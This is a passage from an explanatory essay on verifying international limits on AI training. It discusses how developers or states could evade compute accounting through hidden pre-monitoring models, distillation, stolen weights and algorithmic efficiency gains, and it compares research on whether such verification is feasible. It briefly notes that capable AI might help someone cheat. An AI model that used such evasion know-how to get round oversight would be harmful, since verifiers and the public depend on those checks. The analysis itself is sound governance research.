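The most obvious gap is models trained before monitoring began. A developer could put a finished model on a drive the week before, leave it off the first declaration and never train it again. The verifier could ask for old job logs, bills and backups, much as inspectors did in South Africa, and interview people who worked for the developer at the time. But the developer may have deleted the logs under an ordinary retention policy, and she couldn't tell from the chips what had been trained on them. An amnesty might help, since a developer that can declare old models without punishment has less reason to hide them.

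The danger from an old model depends on how it compares with newer ones. A hidden model from three years ago may become unimportant if companies keep training better ones. But if a treaty has stopped them, the hidden model could remain among the most capable in the world for as long as the treaty lasts. The developer could also improve it with a little further training, which would be unlikely to show up in the compute account.

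A verifier could also miss small and distilled models. When a declared model writes the training data, the verifier may record that work as ordinary inference, and training the smaller model may take too little compute to stand out. This may not matter much if the rules exist because of what very large models can do, but if they concern a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a small model with that ability matters as much as a large one.

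The account would also miss modified copies of another company's weights, because the original training ran on someone else's chips. For published weights, the verifier at least knows which models the developer could have started from, and she can modify and test them herself to see what is possible. She can't do this for stolen weights unless the owner gives her a copy.

The last gap grows over time. As algorithms improve, a model that takes a training run above the threshold today may take one below it in a few years. Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate in 2024 that algorithms improve about threefold a year. This is the natural starting point, but the rate is uncertain and may change. The table shows how much the rate matters for a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

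| Efficiency gain per year | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough | Compute needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Fivefold | 1.4 years | 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP |

A regulator could lower the threshold each year to keep up with gains in training efficiency, but the compute account would have to become more precise at the same rate. With a million H100s running for a year, the verifier can leave 0.8 per cent of the compute unexplained and still rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency tripled every year for four years, she could leave only 0.01 per cent unexplained on the same chips and still rule out an equally capable model.

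The problem might grow more slowly for several reasons. Developers find many of their efficiency gains by running experiments, which also take compute, so strict rules on training might slow those gains. A small secret team might not know the best methods, although it could learn them from published papers or from the declared part of the company. If regulators care mainly about keeping up with the most capable models, the threshold can rise as companies train larger ones. It has to fall only if regulators are worried about a fixed level of ability.

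### Whether verification is feasible

Baker and colleagues conclude from existing research, their own analysis and 18 expert interviews that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI. They found plausible ways to deal with every implementation problem they identified, but they say the methods using chips, network taps and sensors could probably be circumvented until research and infrastructure have progressed substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

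The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion, rating rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after roughly five years of serious effort. One possible system would combine simple verification hardware in each data centre with a separate, jointly inspected data centre for analysing sensitive information. Harack and colleagues assume, in addition to their pessimistic assumption about training spread over many sites, that algorithms may improve quickly and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may also have to cover.

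Scher and Thiergart give more weight to the obstacles. They say that most of the methods need years of research, and that better algorithms, training across many sites and developers' attempts to disguise their work all make verification harder. They also worry that highly capable AI systems might help someone cheat. They still think verification is probably feasible, even if governments need it very soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. That access requires states to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable facilities.

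The two camps are therefore closer than they first appear, and they share some members. Scher is a co-author of the Oxford report, and Brundage contributed to both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. Both camps think verification needs much more research and at least some cooperation from the states involved. They differ mainly on how quickly the technology could be ready and how much access governments would allow.

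Experience so far favours caution about optimistic timetables. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG, the sealed monitoring device for AI chips, in less than two years. Two years later, it remains a proposal. That may be due more to funding than to the technology, but those timetables also depend on funding that nobody has guaranteed.

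The bigger doubt is whether a system designed for large training runs would still cover the important ones by the time it was ready. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year during the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for preparation, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 290,000 H100-hours, which a thousand H100s could complete in twelve days. Harack and colleagues would respond by monitoring small data centres as well as large ones. This fits their assumptions, but inspectors would have to find and equip far more sites.
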